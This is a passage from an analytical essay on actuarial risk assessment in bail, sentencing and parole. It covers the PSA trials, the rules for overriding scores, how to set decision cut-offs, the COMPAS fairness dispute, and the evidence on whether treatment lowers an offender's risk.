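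Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because of needless cash bail. For violent crime, the recommendations' overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges'. Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

The Wisconsin trial and the bail study tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and compared only the rankings of defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, including its cut-off for cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without it set cash bail in about 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so most of the PSA's cash bail recommendations were bound to count as errors for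 that outcome. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the gap between the PSA and the judges. The trial is good evidence against following the PSA's recommendations automatically, but much weaker evidence that the judges were better at identifying risky defendants.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from documents without a hearing. Without the PSA, judges set cash bail against what it would have recommended in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw its recommendation, they did so in 46.1%, and the share of people they released without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24%.

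The Utah judges may have recognised differences in risk that the PSA's recommendation did not reflect. When the PSA favoured release but a judge who had not seen it set cash bail, 14.0% of defendants were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 9.8% when both favoured release. Because the recommendation is a yes or a no, judges could have found this difference in the criminal records that the PSA already uses. Cash bail also affects how long people spend in jail and might change their behaviour. Imai and colleagues warn that we can't tell from raw rates like these whose decisions were better.

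As with sentencing, a risk score doesn't show whether cash bail would help, and Imai and colleagues note that cash bail may even make some people more likely to offend. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant for this reason departs from the recommendation without disputing the forecast.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and expected violent offenders to stay in prison longer. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state turned to risk assessment to make room by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined how judges used the scores. Judges did take them into account, giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges also appeared to use the scores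 less over time.

Judges departed systematically from the tool's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants received harsher ones. Leniency based on age could reflect a view about blame, which a judge may properly consider at sentencing. The racial difference is harder to defend and suggests that discretion can reintroduce a bias that a score excludes.

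In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following the tool strictly would have shortened sentences, reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. These results were close to what the legislature wanted. They depend on the assumption that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

### Results across many courts

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 studies, with more than 1.4 million people, that compared offenders assessed with a tool in real practice with others who were not. Where agencies used a tool, the odds of detention or imprisonment were lower (odds ratio 0.63), especially for low-risk people. If half of a group would otherwise have been locked up, this would cut the share to about 39%. The odds of reoffending were also slightly lower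 (odds ratio 0.85), which would reduce a rate of 30% to about 27%.

Neither result remained significant when the team removed the studies at high risk of bias. Some states adopt tools alongside other reforms meant to reduce imprisonment, and those reforms may explain more of a fall in prison numbers than the tools do. There were also too few studies to show whether tools widen or narrow racial differences. So although tools are more accurate than clinical judgment, they have not clearly improved outcomes, probably in part because decision-makers are free to ignore them.

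### Rules for overriding a score

An agency that banned overrides would have to treat the burglar who can't walk as high risk. It could instead allow a few overrides and check how they turn out.

The assessor should give written reasons before the override takes effect. She should name the fact that led her to override the score, say how she verified it, and explain why the score doesn't already reflect it. She should also state the reoffending rate she now expects, because without it nobody can later tell whether she was right.

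The agency should list the permitted grounds in advance. These would include a disability confirmed by a doctor or a specific recent threat, but not closeness to a cut-off or a general impression of the person's character. A list may not be enough, however. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court staff could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, yet they recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of jail.

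Upward overrides therefore need a stricter rule. An officer who wants closer supervision because a repeat offence would be especially serious can request it for that reason without changing the risk level. For other upward changes, the agency could require a second opinion. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to do this, in which a person and an algorithm decide separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. In six datasets, including one on rearrest, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

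Combining officers' judgments with the tool's works best when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If officers are right 65% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the combination is right about 74% of the time. If officers are right only 60% of the time and the tool 80%, the combination is still right about 74% of the time, so following the tool alone would be better. Officers and tools probably make some of the same mistakes because both rely heavily on criminal history, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

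Finally, the agency should record each assessor's overrides and score their accuracy. Suppose officers raise 100 people from a level at which 30% reoffend to one at which 50% do. By the Brier score, the overrides improved accuracy if more than 40 of the 100 reoffend. If 33 do, the original scores were more accurate. Probation offices are well placed to keep such records because the people they supervise live in the community whether their scores were raised or lowered. As noted earlier, a parole board can check little besides its downward overrides.

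One officer's record of overrides takes years to become informative. The margin of error on the reoffending rate is about 21 percentage points with 20 overrides and still about 10 with 100. Until then, an office can pool its officers' results and compare them by the grounds given for each override. If officers often override on the same ground and are usually right, the instrument's developers can add it as an item, and officers will no longer need to override the score for it.

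## Applying a group's rate to one person and setting a cut-off

A score gives the rate of reoffending among people who share it. A common objection to actuarial instruments is that this group rate is no evidence about the one person before the court.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion also requires a third, that evidence about a person can come only from that person. Hardly anyone accepts this outside the courtroom. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, gives the example of a 50-year-old man who learns that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years. He would be foolish to ignore this when deciding whether to buy an annuity that starts paying at 65.

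### Allport and Hill

Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport called it a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes affecting him could predict which.

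If a forecaster knows only that a boy comes from a broken home, the group's rate of 80% is the best forecast. This holds even if Allport was right about the boy and each boy's future is already fixed, because no court knows all the causes.

Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered doctors who rejected statistics because every patient is unique. If that is a good reason, he wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". Doctors also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients, sometimes only two or three of them. Likewise, a psychologist who finds a prisoner's remorse reassuring is relying on how other remorseful prisoners behaved, and she has probably never counted them. The objection therefore gives the expert no advantage, though Hill's reply doesn't show that any particular table suits a given prisoner.

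### Error margins for one person

In 2007 the objection took a statistical form. Actuarial instruments inform "life-and-death decisions about individuals", as Hart, Michie and Cooke put it in *Authors' reply* (2007), a response to their critics, and they wanted to know how precise the forecasts are for one person. (Hart later co-wrote Version 3 of the HCR-20, an SPJ tool.)

Hart and colleagues used data on 618 people whom the VRAG's developers had sorted into nine categories by score. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again. A standard formula, which uses only the observed rate and the number of people, gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for that rate. To get a margin of error for an individual, Hart and colleagues kept the rate at 35% and changed the number of people from 116 to 1, which widened the interval to between 3% and 91%. The individual intervals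 for the other categories were about as wide, and Hart and colleagues concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

Many clinicians found this argument convincing. Mossman reports that two psychologists advised their colleagues to stop giving courts estimates of individual risk. In 2013 Hart and Cooke doubted that actuarial instruments could meet the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence.

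Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reject the calculation altogether. A sample of one person contains either one violent person or none, so it can't have a rate of 35%. In addition, the formula estimates a group's rate, and setting the sample size to one doesn't make it estimate an individual's risk.

The calculation mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the rate in the fifth category, and it shrinks with more data. With 11,600 people instead of 116, the interval would run from about 34% to 36%. The other is about whether one man in that category will be violent, and no amount of data on other people removes it. Even if the rate were known to be exactly 35%, the best forecast would have an average Brier penalty of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Estimating the rate from only 116 people raises that penalty by about 0.002,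 or less than 1%.

The card game that Hart and colleagues used to illustrate their method shows the problem with it. A player wins unless the dealer gives him a diamond. They put his chance of winning a single deal at 75%, with an interval from 12% to 99%. But the player knows what is in the deck, so he knows that his chance is exactly 75%. Mossman points out that 75 cents would be a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he wins, and the player can be confident of that price even though he can't be confident of winning.

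An interval for the outcome itself would be no more useful. A prisoner either reoffends (1) or does not (0), so any interval meant to cover the outcome 95% of the time must include both values whenever the probability of reoffending is between 5% and 95%. Suppose a new test sorted prisoners into one group with a 10% reoffending rate and another with a 90% rate. The interval would run from 0 to 1 for every prisoner, even though the test would be very useful to a parole board.

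Imrey and Dawid use two imaginary populations to show that better statistics cannot reveal each man's own risk from the usual kind of follow-up data. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will, much as Allport believed. A researcher who draws two people at random from either population has a 36% chance of finding two reoffenders, a 48% chance of finding one and a 16% chance of finding none. Larger samples don't help, because the probabilities are still the same for both populations. To tell the populations apart, the researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors do with migraine or epilepsy, but nobody wants to release a violent man repeatedly to measure his risk.

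The critics' point about small samples is fair. One of the later analyses by Hart and Cooke used 90 men, of whom 16 reoffended, and an instrument built on so few cases will give unreliable rates. More data would fix this, and better use of the existing data would help. Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve through all nine VRAG categories, which narrowed the interval for the fifth category to between 27% and 35%. They could then distinguish five levels of risk, where Hart and colleagues had found three. But the narrower interval depends on the curve being right, and the rate observed in that category, 35%, is at the interval's upper edge.

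Requiring narrow individual intervals would also rule out every other method of assessing risk. A clinician who rates one patient low and another high on the HCR-20 implies that the second is more likely to be violent, and she can't give a narrow interval for either.

### One man in many groups

It is harder to decide which group's rate to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, surveys the many meanings of "individual risk" and distinguishes between approaches that start from groups and those that start from individuals. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) quotes his warning that a risk calculated from groups "will depend on the choice of background variables".

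The Californian who killed a shopkeeper belongs to many groups. The three-year conviction rate was 39.5% for everyone who left the state's prisons and 3.8% for people released after a full parole hearing. The second group is the better guide because it is part of the first and resembles him more. But he also belongs to the group of former heroin users and the group of prisoners who recently broke a rule. Neither of these two groups contains the other, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

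The natural way to estimate a person's risk is to use the reoffending rate among people who share all his characteristics, but there may be very few of them. If 20 such people had left prison and two had reoffended, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. A regression gets around the small sample by also using data from people who share only some of his characteristics, on the assumption that each factor has much the same effect in everyone.

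The same problem gives Reed two possible five-year rates, 9.2% on the routine norms and 17.3% on the high-risk norms. The relative gap is wider at lower scores, with rates of 4.6% and 11.3% for a man who scores 2. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarises a study of 7,224 men in 12 routine samples. The base rates differed significantly between samples, but the score's ability to rank the men varied no more than chance would explain. An evaluator can therefore be surer of Reed's rank than of his percentage. The researchers recommend using the routine rates unless there is a strong reason to use the others. Following that advice would also make it harder for each side's expert to pick the table that suits their case.

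Reed's group will change again after his release. Helmus and colleagues advise evaluators to lower their estimate the longer a man lives in the community without a new sexual offence. A conviction for a nonsexual crime offsets about 3.3 years of that time.

Two different forecasts for the same man can both be well calibrated. Suppose 500 men reoffend at a rate of 10% and another 500 at 30%. A forecaster who gives all 1,000 men 20% is well calibrated, and so is one who gives the first group 10% and the second 30%. The second forecaster has the lower Brier penalty, 0.15 against 0.16. We can therefore often choose between groupings by testing which one forecasts new cases better. This requires outcome data for both groupings, and where the data are missing, somebody has to judge which grouping to use and defend that judgment.

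### From a probability to a decision

A court needs a cut-off to turn a probability into a decision, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a man will reoffend if released. Let D be the cost of wrongful detention, meaning the detention of someone who would not have reoffended, and let R be the cost of wrongful release, meaning the release of someone who does. If the court detains him, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. If it releases him, the expected cost is p × R. Detention has the lower expected cost when

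p × R > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D ÷ (D + R).

The cut-off is therefore the weight given to wrongful detention divided by the combined weight of wrongful detention and wrongful release. If wrongful release counts four times as heavily, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Among people exactly at that cut-off, a court would detain four who would not have reoffended for every one who would. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that wrongful release should count between 2.6 and more than 15 times as heavily, which give very different cut-offs.

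| Weight of wrongful release relative to wrongful detention | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2.6 times | 28% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 15 times | 6% |

The norms in dispute give Reed a rate of either 9.2% or 17.3%. Both figures are below a cut-off of 20% and above a cut-off of 6%, so the choice of norms would not change the decision at either cut-off. It matters only if the cut-off lies between the two figures, which means counting wrongful release as about five to ten times as bad as wrongful detention. Once the court has set its cut-off, a disagreement between experts about the percentage may therefore not affect the decision.

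The margin of error of a group's rate matters in a similar way. In the VRAG's fourth category, 17% were violent again, with a margin of error from 11% to 25%. A court with a cut-off of 20% should release a man in this category because 17% is its best estimate, but better data might change that decision. Better data probably wouldn't change the decision for a man in the first few categories or the last few.

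The formula gives a sound cut-off only if the losses entered into it are accurate. Detaining a man who would have reoffended still deprives him of his liberty and costs the state money, so R should be the harm of the new offence minus the losses from the detention that would have prevented it. The formula also treats detention as fully effective. If a man detained for two years would commit the same offence on release, detention has only delayed the harm. A court with a third option, such as close supervision, should compare the expected losses of all three.

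### Who should set the costs

Any cut-off implies a judgment about how bad it is to wrongly call someone dangerous compared with wrongly calling him safe, even if nobody writes that judgment down. A clinician who calls a man dangerous when violence is "more likely than not" has treated the two mistakes as equally bad. A company that prints "high risk" next to a score of 8 has also chosen a cut-off, and a judge may follow it without knowing what weight it gives each mistake. American laws on confining sexual offenders after their sentences typically ask whether a man is "likely" to offend again, and Mossman notes that courts disagree about what probability that means.

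Statisticians have no special authority to weigh these considerations, which Imrey and Dawid leave to social policy. Martínez-Garay (2023), in *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, argues that research can show a policy's effects but can't by itself establish which policy is preferable, and warns against presenting political choices as technical ones.

I think legislatures should decide how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not have. They should decide this separately for different kinds of harm, since wrongly releasing a burglar is a less serious mistake than wrongly releasing a murderer. Judges could then apply the resulting cut-offs, and assessors would report a probability without deciding whether it is high enough to justify detention. Legislators may be reluctant to say in public how many harmless people they would detain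 to prevent one assault. But if they don't, judges and psychologists will each decide privately and reach different answers.

A person can also reject the whole calculation and hold that the state should never confine anyone for what he might do. Mossman has some sympathy with those who object to using the principles of rational betting to decide whom to confine, but he points out that their objection is moral or legal and doesn't depend on how precise risk scores are.

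### The COMPAS dispute

A single cut-off can produce very different error rates in two groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) reports that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against black people.

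Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both races. Black and white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate, so the label's positive predictive value was similar for both groups.

Both sides' figures were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect instrument can't satisfy both standards. The table shows why, using those base rates and an invented instrument. In each group, 60% of the people it labels high risk and 30% of those it labels low risk reoffend.

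| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 700 | 300 |
| of these, reoffend | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 300 | 700 |
| of these, reoffend | 90 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 90 of 510 (18%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

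The label means the same in both groups, but the first group must contain more high-risk people to reach its higher base rate. It therefore has more false positives, and fewer non-reoffenders to share them. Chouldechova's equation, which rearranges the earlier formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), expresses this for any instrument:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity.

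If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Equal error rates would instead make their PPVs differ. An instrument with 70% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate in both groups would have a PPV of 71% for black defendants and 60% for white defendants, so a judge should take the same label more seriously for a black defendant than for a white one.

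Critics of ProPublica also said it had set its cut-off too low by counting medium scores as high risk. Chouldechova found that error rates were still clearly unequal at the higher cut-off the critics preferred. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result without any cut-off. A calibrated score can't have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and also the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

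The choice between these standards can affect how long people serve. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk label 36 months and everyone else 12. At ProPublica's false positive rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not have. A court could remove the difference by using a higher cut-off for black defendants. But it would then release a black defendant at a risk level at which it would detain a white one, which amounts to weighing wrongful detention differently for each race.

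All of this assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that COMPAS researchers count rearrests and that policing affects who is rearrested. If 60% of both groups committed new crimes and the police caught 85% of the offenders in one group and 65% in the other, the result would be 51% and 39%, the rates recorded in Broward County. On this view, making a model fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime, because some of the accuracy it loses is in predicting arrests. They also find that models like COMPAS increase the racial bias already in the data. But as they acknowledge, nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from policing.

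Judges who use no instrument face the same constraint. Chouldechova's equation contains only counts of people, so it holds however a court decides whom to treat as dangerous. A judge who relies on impressions alone must also have unequal error rates if the base rates differ and the people she jails would have reoffended equally often in both groups. ProPublica could calculate the error rates of COMPAS because every defendant had a recorded score. A judge seldom records a forecast, and nobody can observe what the people she jailed would have done, so her error rates may be just as unequal without anyone being able to show it.

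## Judging whether treatment has changed a person

A prisoner who asks for release often argues that his group's past reoffending rate no longer applies to him, because treatment has changed him. The Californian who killed a shopkeeper has finished a course on violence and describes the killing without excuses. Reed, the invented man with a Static-99R score of 4, might complete a programme for sexual offenders and tell a board that he now understands what he did to his victim. His score would still be 4, since none of the Static-99R's ten items covers treatment. An interviewer can consider his account, but Reed has good reason to give it whether or not it is true.

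### Admission, empathy and progress in treatment

Boards and therapists both tend to judge change by whether the man admits the offence, regrets it, feels for the victim and works hard in treatment. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005), in *The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders*, tested most of these signs by pooling 82 studies of 29,450 sexual offenders. They measured each sign by d, which is the gap between the average reoffender and the average non-reoffender in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table gives their results for new sexual offences, with two better predictors at the bottom for comparison. The last column converts d to an AUC, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

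| Factor | Studies | d | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of the offence | 9 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Lack of victim empathy | 5 | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Low motivation at the start of treatment | 12 | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Poor progress in treatment | 7 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Poor self-regulation, such as impulsiveness | 15 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.60 |
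| Sexual preoccupation | 6 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.61 |

Men who denied their offences were about as likely to commit another as men who admitted them. Men who seemed to lack empathy reoffended slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance. Together, the clinical signs had a detectable but tiny link with reoffending of any kind (d = 0.12).

The review did not include remorse as a factor, so the evidence on it is indirect. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon suggest that sincere remorse is hard to recognise in a criminal justice setting. They also point out that few people willingly reveal all their faults, and that a man who plays down his crime at least shows that he knows it was wrong. Denial can therefore come from shame as well as defiance, and their opposite effects on reoffending may cancel out in the averages.

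The selective labels problem may hide part of the effect. If boards usually refuse men who deny their offences, the deniers they do release probably have something else in their favour, such as a short record.

Staff ratings of progress in treatment predicted reoffending better when they were highly structured. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon mention two studies of such ratings, with d values of 0.50 and 0.55, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.65. They singled these out as successes, so other structured ratings will probably predict less well. Still, the results suggest that the usual programme reports predict poorly partly because phrases like "he has made good progress" have no fixed meaning.

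### Psychopathic men who do well in treatment

Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, studied 283 men from a Canadian treatment programme. Staff had rated the men's behaviour in sessions, the quality of their homework, their motivation and how much they had changed. Over an average of 32 months at risk, good ratings had no relation to parole failure or to reoffending in general, and men with good ratings committed serious offences, meaning violent or sexual ones, more often. The researchers had expected these men to do better after release. Men who scored high on both psychopathy and treatment behaviour were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a serious new offence.

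The finding did not hold up in a later study, although it had an obvious explanation, that manipulative men had learned in treatment what therapists wanted to hear. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer and used a national police database, which recorded their offences more completely. Psychopathy still predicted serious reoffending, but treatment behaviour no longer did, either alone or in combination with psychopathy. The fuller records narrowed the gaps between the groups of men, while the longer follow-up did not account for the difference between the two studies.

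Barbaree also co-wrote a larger study, *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2006), which followed 418 men for an average of more than five years after treatment in prison. Ratings of how they had responded to treatment did not predict serious or sexual reoffending. Among the men with high psychopathy scores, those who had responded badly committed new sexual offences sooner, the reverse of what the 1999 result would suggest. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the men who had not finished the programme, so it may have reflected dropping out rather than a poor response to treatment.

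The later studies remove the reason to treat a psychopathic man's good behaviour as a sign of danger, but they don't show that it should reassure a board.

Psychopathic prisoners may nevertheless be good at persuading parole boards. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Men high in psychopathy were about 2.5 times as likely to get conditional release, although they had committed more violent and nonviolent offences. This was true of both sexual and other offenders. Porter and colleagues had predicted it, on the theory that such men act convincingly at hearings. The files can't confirm that theory, because they record the board's decision but not what influenced it. Men with long records may also have had more hearings, and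 so more chances of release.

People are generally poor at telling when someone is lying. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether a speaker was telling the truth. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. Police officers and others who deal with liars at work did no better.

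Suppose half the prisoners who tell a board they have changed are lying. A board with this level of skill would believe 61% of the honest men and 53% of the liars, so about 54% of the men it believed would be honest. Most of the experiments used short recordings of people telling unimportant lies, and the judges had no records to check. A board with a thorough file should do better, but only because it could check the prisoner's account against the records.

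### Scoring a man twice

A board can compare dynamic risk factors measured before and after treatment instead of relying on how sincere an offender seems. The Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense version (VRS-SO) is one scale designed to do this for sexual offenders. Assessors rate a man when he enters a programme and again when he leaves, and the difference is his change score.

Raw change scores are misleading because the riskiest men have the most room to improve. On a risk scale, one man might drop from 40 points to 32 and another from 15 to 13. The first has improved four times as much but is probably still more dangerous. An extreme first score is also likely to be partly measurement error, so a second score would tend to be less extreme even if the man had not changed. Researchers therefore compare men who started with the same risk and check whether those who improved more reoffended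 less.

Sexual offenders who improve on a risk scale during treatment seem to reoffend less. In *A Prospective Multisite Examination of Dynamic Sexual Violence Risk*, Olver, Nicholaichuk and colleagues (2020) followed 570 treated men in Canada for an average of about ten years. After allowing for initial risk, each point of improvement on the VRS-SO was associated with a 6% to 12% lower rate of sexual or violent reoffending, depending on the analysis. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the scale, so somewhat weaker results might be expected elsewhere. Because every man had received treatment, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme rather than from growing older.

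The evidence is weaker for violent men. *Risk relevance of psychometric assessment and evaluator ratings of dynamic risk factors* tested several measures that programmes commonly use to judge progress, on high-risk violent offenders followed for an average of three years. After the researchers adjusted for scores before treatment, change on few of the measures convincingly predicted reoffending. Improvement on the Violence Risk Scale, which is related to the VRS-SO, was associated with less reoffending in general but not with less violence. A board considering the Californian should therefore give a change score less weight than a board considering Reed.

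### Improvement or just newer information

A change score can add accuracy simply because the second assessment is more recent. Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek (2023), in *Does Risk Change Simply Indicate Current Risk for Recidivism or Something More?*, warn against reading more into it than that. The algebra shows why. If F is the first score and S is the second, the improvement is F − S, and for any weights a and b,

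a × F − b × (F − S) = (a − b) × F + b × S.

A forecast that uses the first score and the improvement is identical to one that uses both scores. If improvement helps predict reoffending, this may only mean that a man's present condition matters more than his condition two years ago.

Suppose two men both score 12 today, but one scored 18 before treatment and the other has always scored 12. If only present risk matters, they should get the same forecast. If the ratings contain random error, the first man's forecast should be slightly higher, because his 12 is more likely to be too low by chance. A board that lowered his forecast further because of his progress would be mistaken, since his current score already reflects it.

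There is some evidence that recent changes in a person's risk scores help predict reoffending. *Do Some Dynamic Risk Factors Signal Imminent Recidivism?* (Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek, 2023) examined high-risk parolees in New Zealand, whose supervisors rated them repeatedly, including on acute factors, which can change within days. Short-term changes in the acute scores and the amount they fluctuated both predicted imminent reoffending, even after the researchers allowed for the latest score. These findings are useful to a parole officer who sees a man every week, but have little bearing on a board that must forecast the next several years.

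Recent scores predict reoffending better than old ones. Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, analysed probation officers' ratings of 4,221 men in British Columbia convicted of sexual offences. They measured accuracy as the chance that, of two men, the one with the higher score reoffends first, which is close to an AUC. One of the scales, the ACUTE-2007, has seven items, such as access to victims and substance abuse. Its accuracy for sexual reoffending within 180 days was 0.626 with a man's first score, 0.652 with a score updated every 180 days and 0.671 with the latest score. For the slower-changing STABLE-2007, using the latest score raised accuracy only from 0.686 to 0.701.

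Lee and colleagues recommend scoring the ACUTE-2007 at every meeting, or at least every 30 days, and the STABLE-2007 every six months. Only 104 men in the ACUTE-2007 analysis reoffended sexually, so the exact figures are uncertain. Officers may also have raised some men's scores because they had heard the men were under police investigation, in which case the latest scores would partly reflect offences that had already happened.

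### Criticism of dynamic factors

To count as dynamic, a factor must predict reoffending and be able to change, and improvement in it must predict less reoffending. Davies and colleagues note in the New Zealand study that few studies have clearly shown that improvement predicts less reoffending for individual factors, as opposed to whole scales.

Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024), in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, examined 26 meta-analyses of the model and found that most were of poor quality. The model, which is the basis of many prison programmes and of the Level of Service instruments, holds that treatment should concentrate on high-risk people and on the dynamic factors linked to their offending, such as drug use and criminal friends. Tools that measure these factors had a pooled AUC of 0.67, which fell to 0.64 when the team excluded reviews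 written by the tools' developers. Unlike Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, they found a link between low motivation and worse results, though their evidence covered dropping out of treatment as well as reoffending.

Critics' most important objection is that the model's supporters confuse prediction with cause. Unemployed men may reoffend more often because they drink, and drinking may also be why they lost their jobs. Finding such a man a job would improve his score without making him less likely to reoffend.

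This matters less for a forecast than for treatment. If men whose scores fall reoffend less, a board can use the fall without knowing what caused it. But once a prisoner's release depends on the score, he has a reason to improve whatever it measures. He might take a prison job he doesn't want or give the approved answers about his attitudes. If a factor is only a marker of risk, improving it for show makes it a worse predictor. Researchers can detect this only by checking the scale again after boards have started to rely on it.

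### Years without an offence

Staying offence-free in the community is harder to fake than a change in attitude. In 2014, Karl Hanson and three colleagues reported that 22% of high-risk sexual offenders committed a new sexual offence within five years of release. Among men initially classed as high-risk who had gone ten years without one, the rate over the next five years was 4.2%. *Long-Term Recidivism Studies Show That Desistance Is the Norm* (2018) concludes that, for offenders more generally, most people's risk resembles that of the general population after about ten offence-free years, or five for juveniles.

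The reoffending rate among men who remain offence-free would fall over time even if nobody changed. Suppose that 20 of 100 released men have a 60% chance of reoffending in any five-year period and the other 80 have a 5% chance. In the first five years, 12 of the first group and 4 of the second reoffend, a rate of 16%. That leaves 8 high-risk men and 76 low-risk men, and their expected rate over the next five years is about 10%. The rate falls because most of the high-risk men are no longer in the offence-free group. Some men do change, for instance as they age, and this lowers the rate further. A forecaster can use the lower rate without knowing which explanation applies to a particular man.

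The Static-99R norms imply a similar decline for Reed. Of 1,000 men with his score, 92 would commit a new sexual offence within five years and 139 within ten. So of the 908 who did not reoffend in the first five years, 47 (5.2%) would do so in the next five. Expressed as a rate over time, the risk in the second period is about 55% of the risk in the first.

Most prisoners have no such record. The Californian has been in prison for 24 years, with no opportunity to rob a shop. A board could let him build up some evidence through escorted visits, day release and a stay in a hostel, although a few months without an offence would barely change his forecast. A person with a clean record may also have committed offences that nobody reported.

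### Revising Reed's forecast

Reed's five-year rate on the routine norms is 9.2%. He then completes a programme, and his therapist reports that he did better than about 84% of the men she treats, which puts him one standard deviation above average. With a d of 0.14, the figure for unstructured and structured ratings together, her report multiplies his estimated odds of reoffending by about 0.87 and lowers the forecast to 8.1%.

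His VRS-SO score also falls by three points more than is usual for men who started at his level. Only these extra points count, because many of the men whose scores were used to set the norms had probably received treatment too. The study of 570 men gives a multiplier for the rate of reoffending of between 0.878 and 0.938 per point. Applying a middle value of 0.91 three times lowers his estimated rate by about a quarter, which gives a forecast of 6.2%.

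The board releases him, and he lives in the community for five years without a new sexual offence. Multiplying by the 55% from the norms gives 3.4% for the following five years.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Five-year forecast | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R score of 4 | None | 9.2% | None |
| Good programme report | 0.87 (odds) | 8.1% | −1.1 |
| Three extra points of improvement | 0.91³ (rate) | 6.2% | −1.9 |
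| Five offence-free years | 0.55 (rate) | 3.4% | −2.8 |

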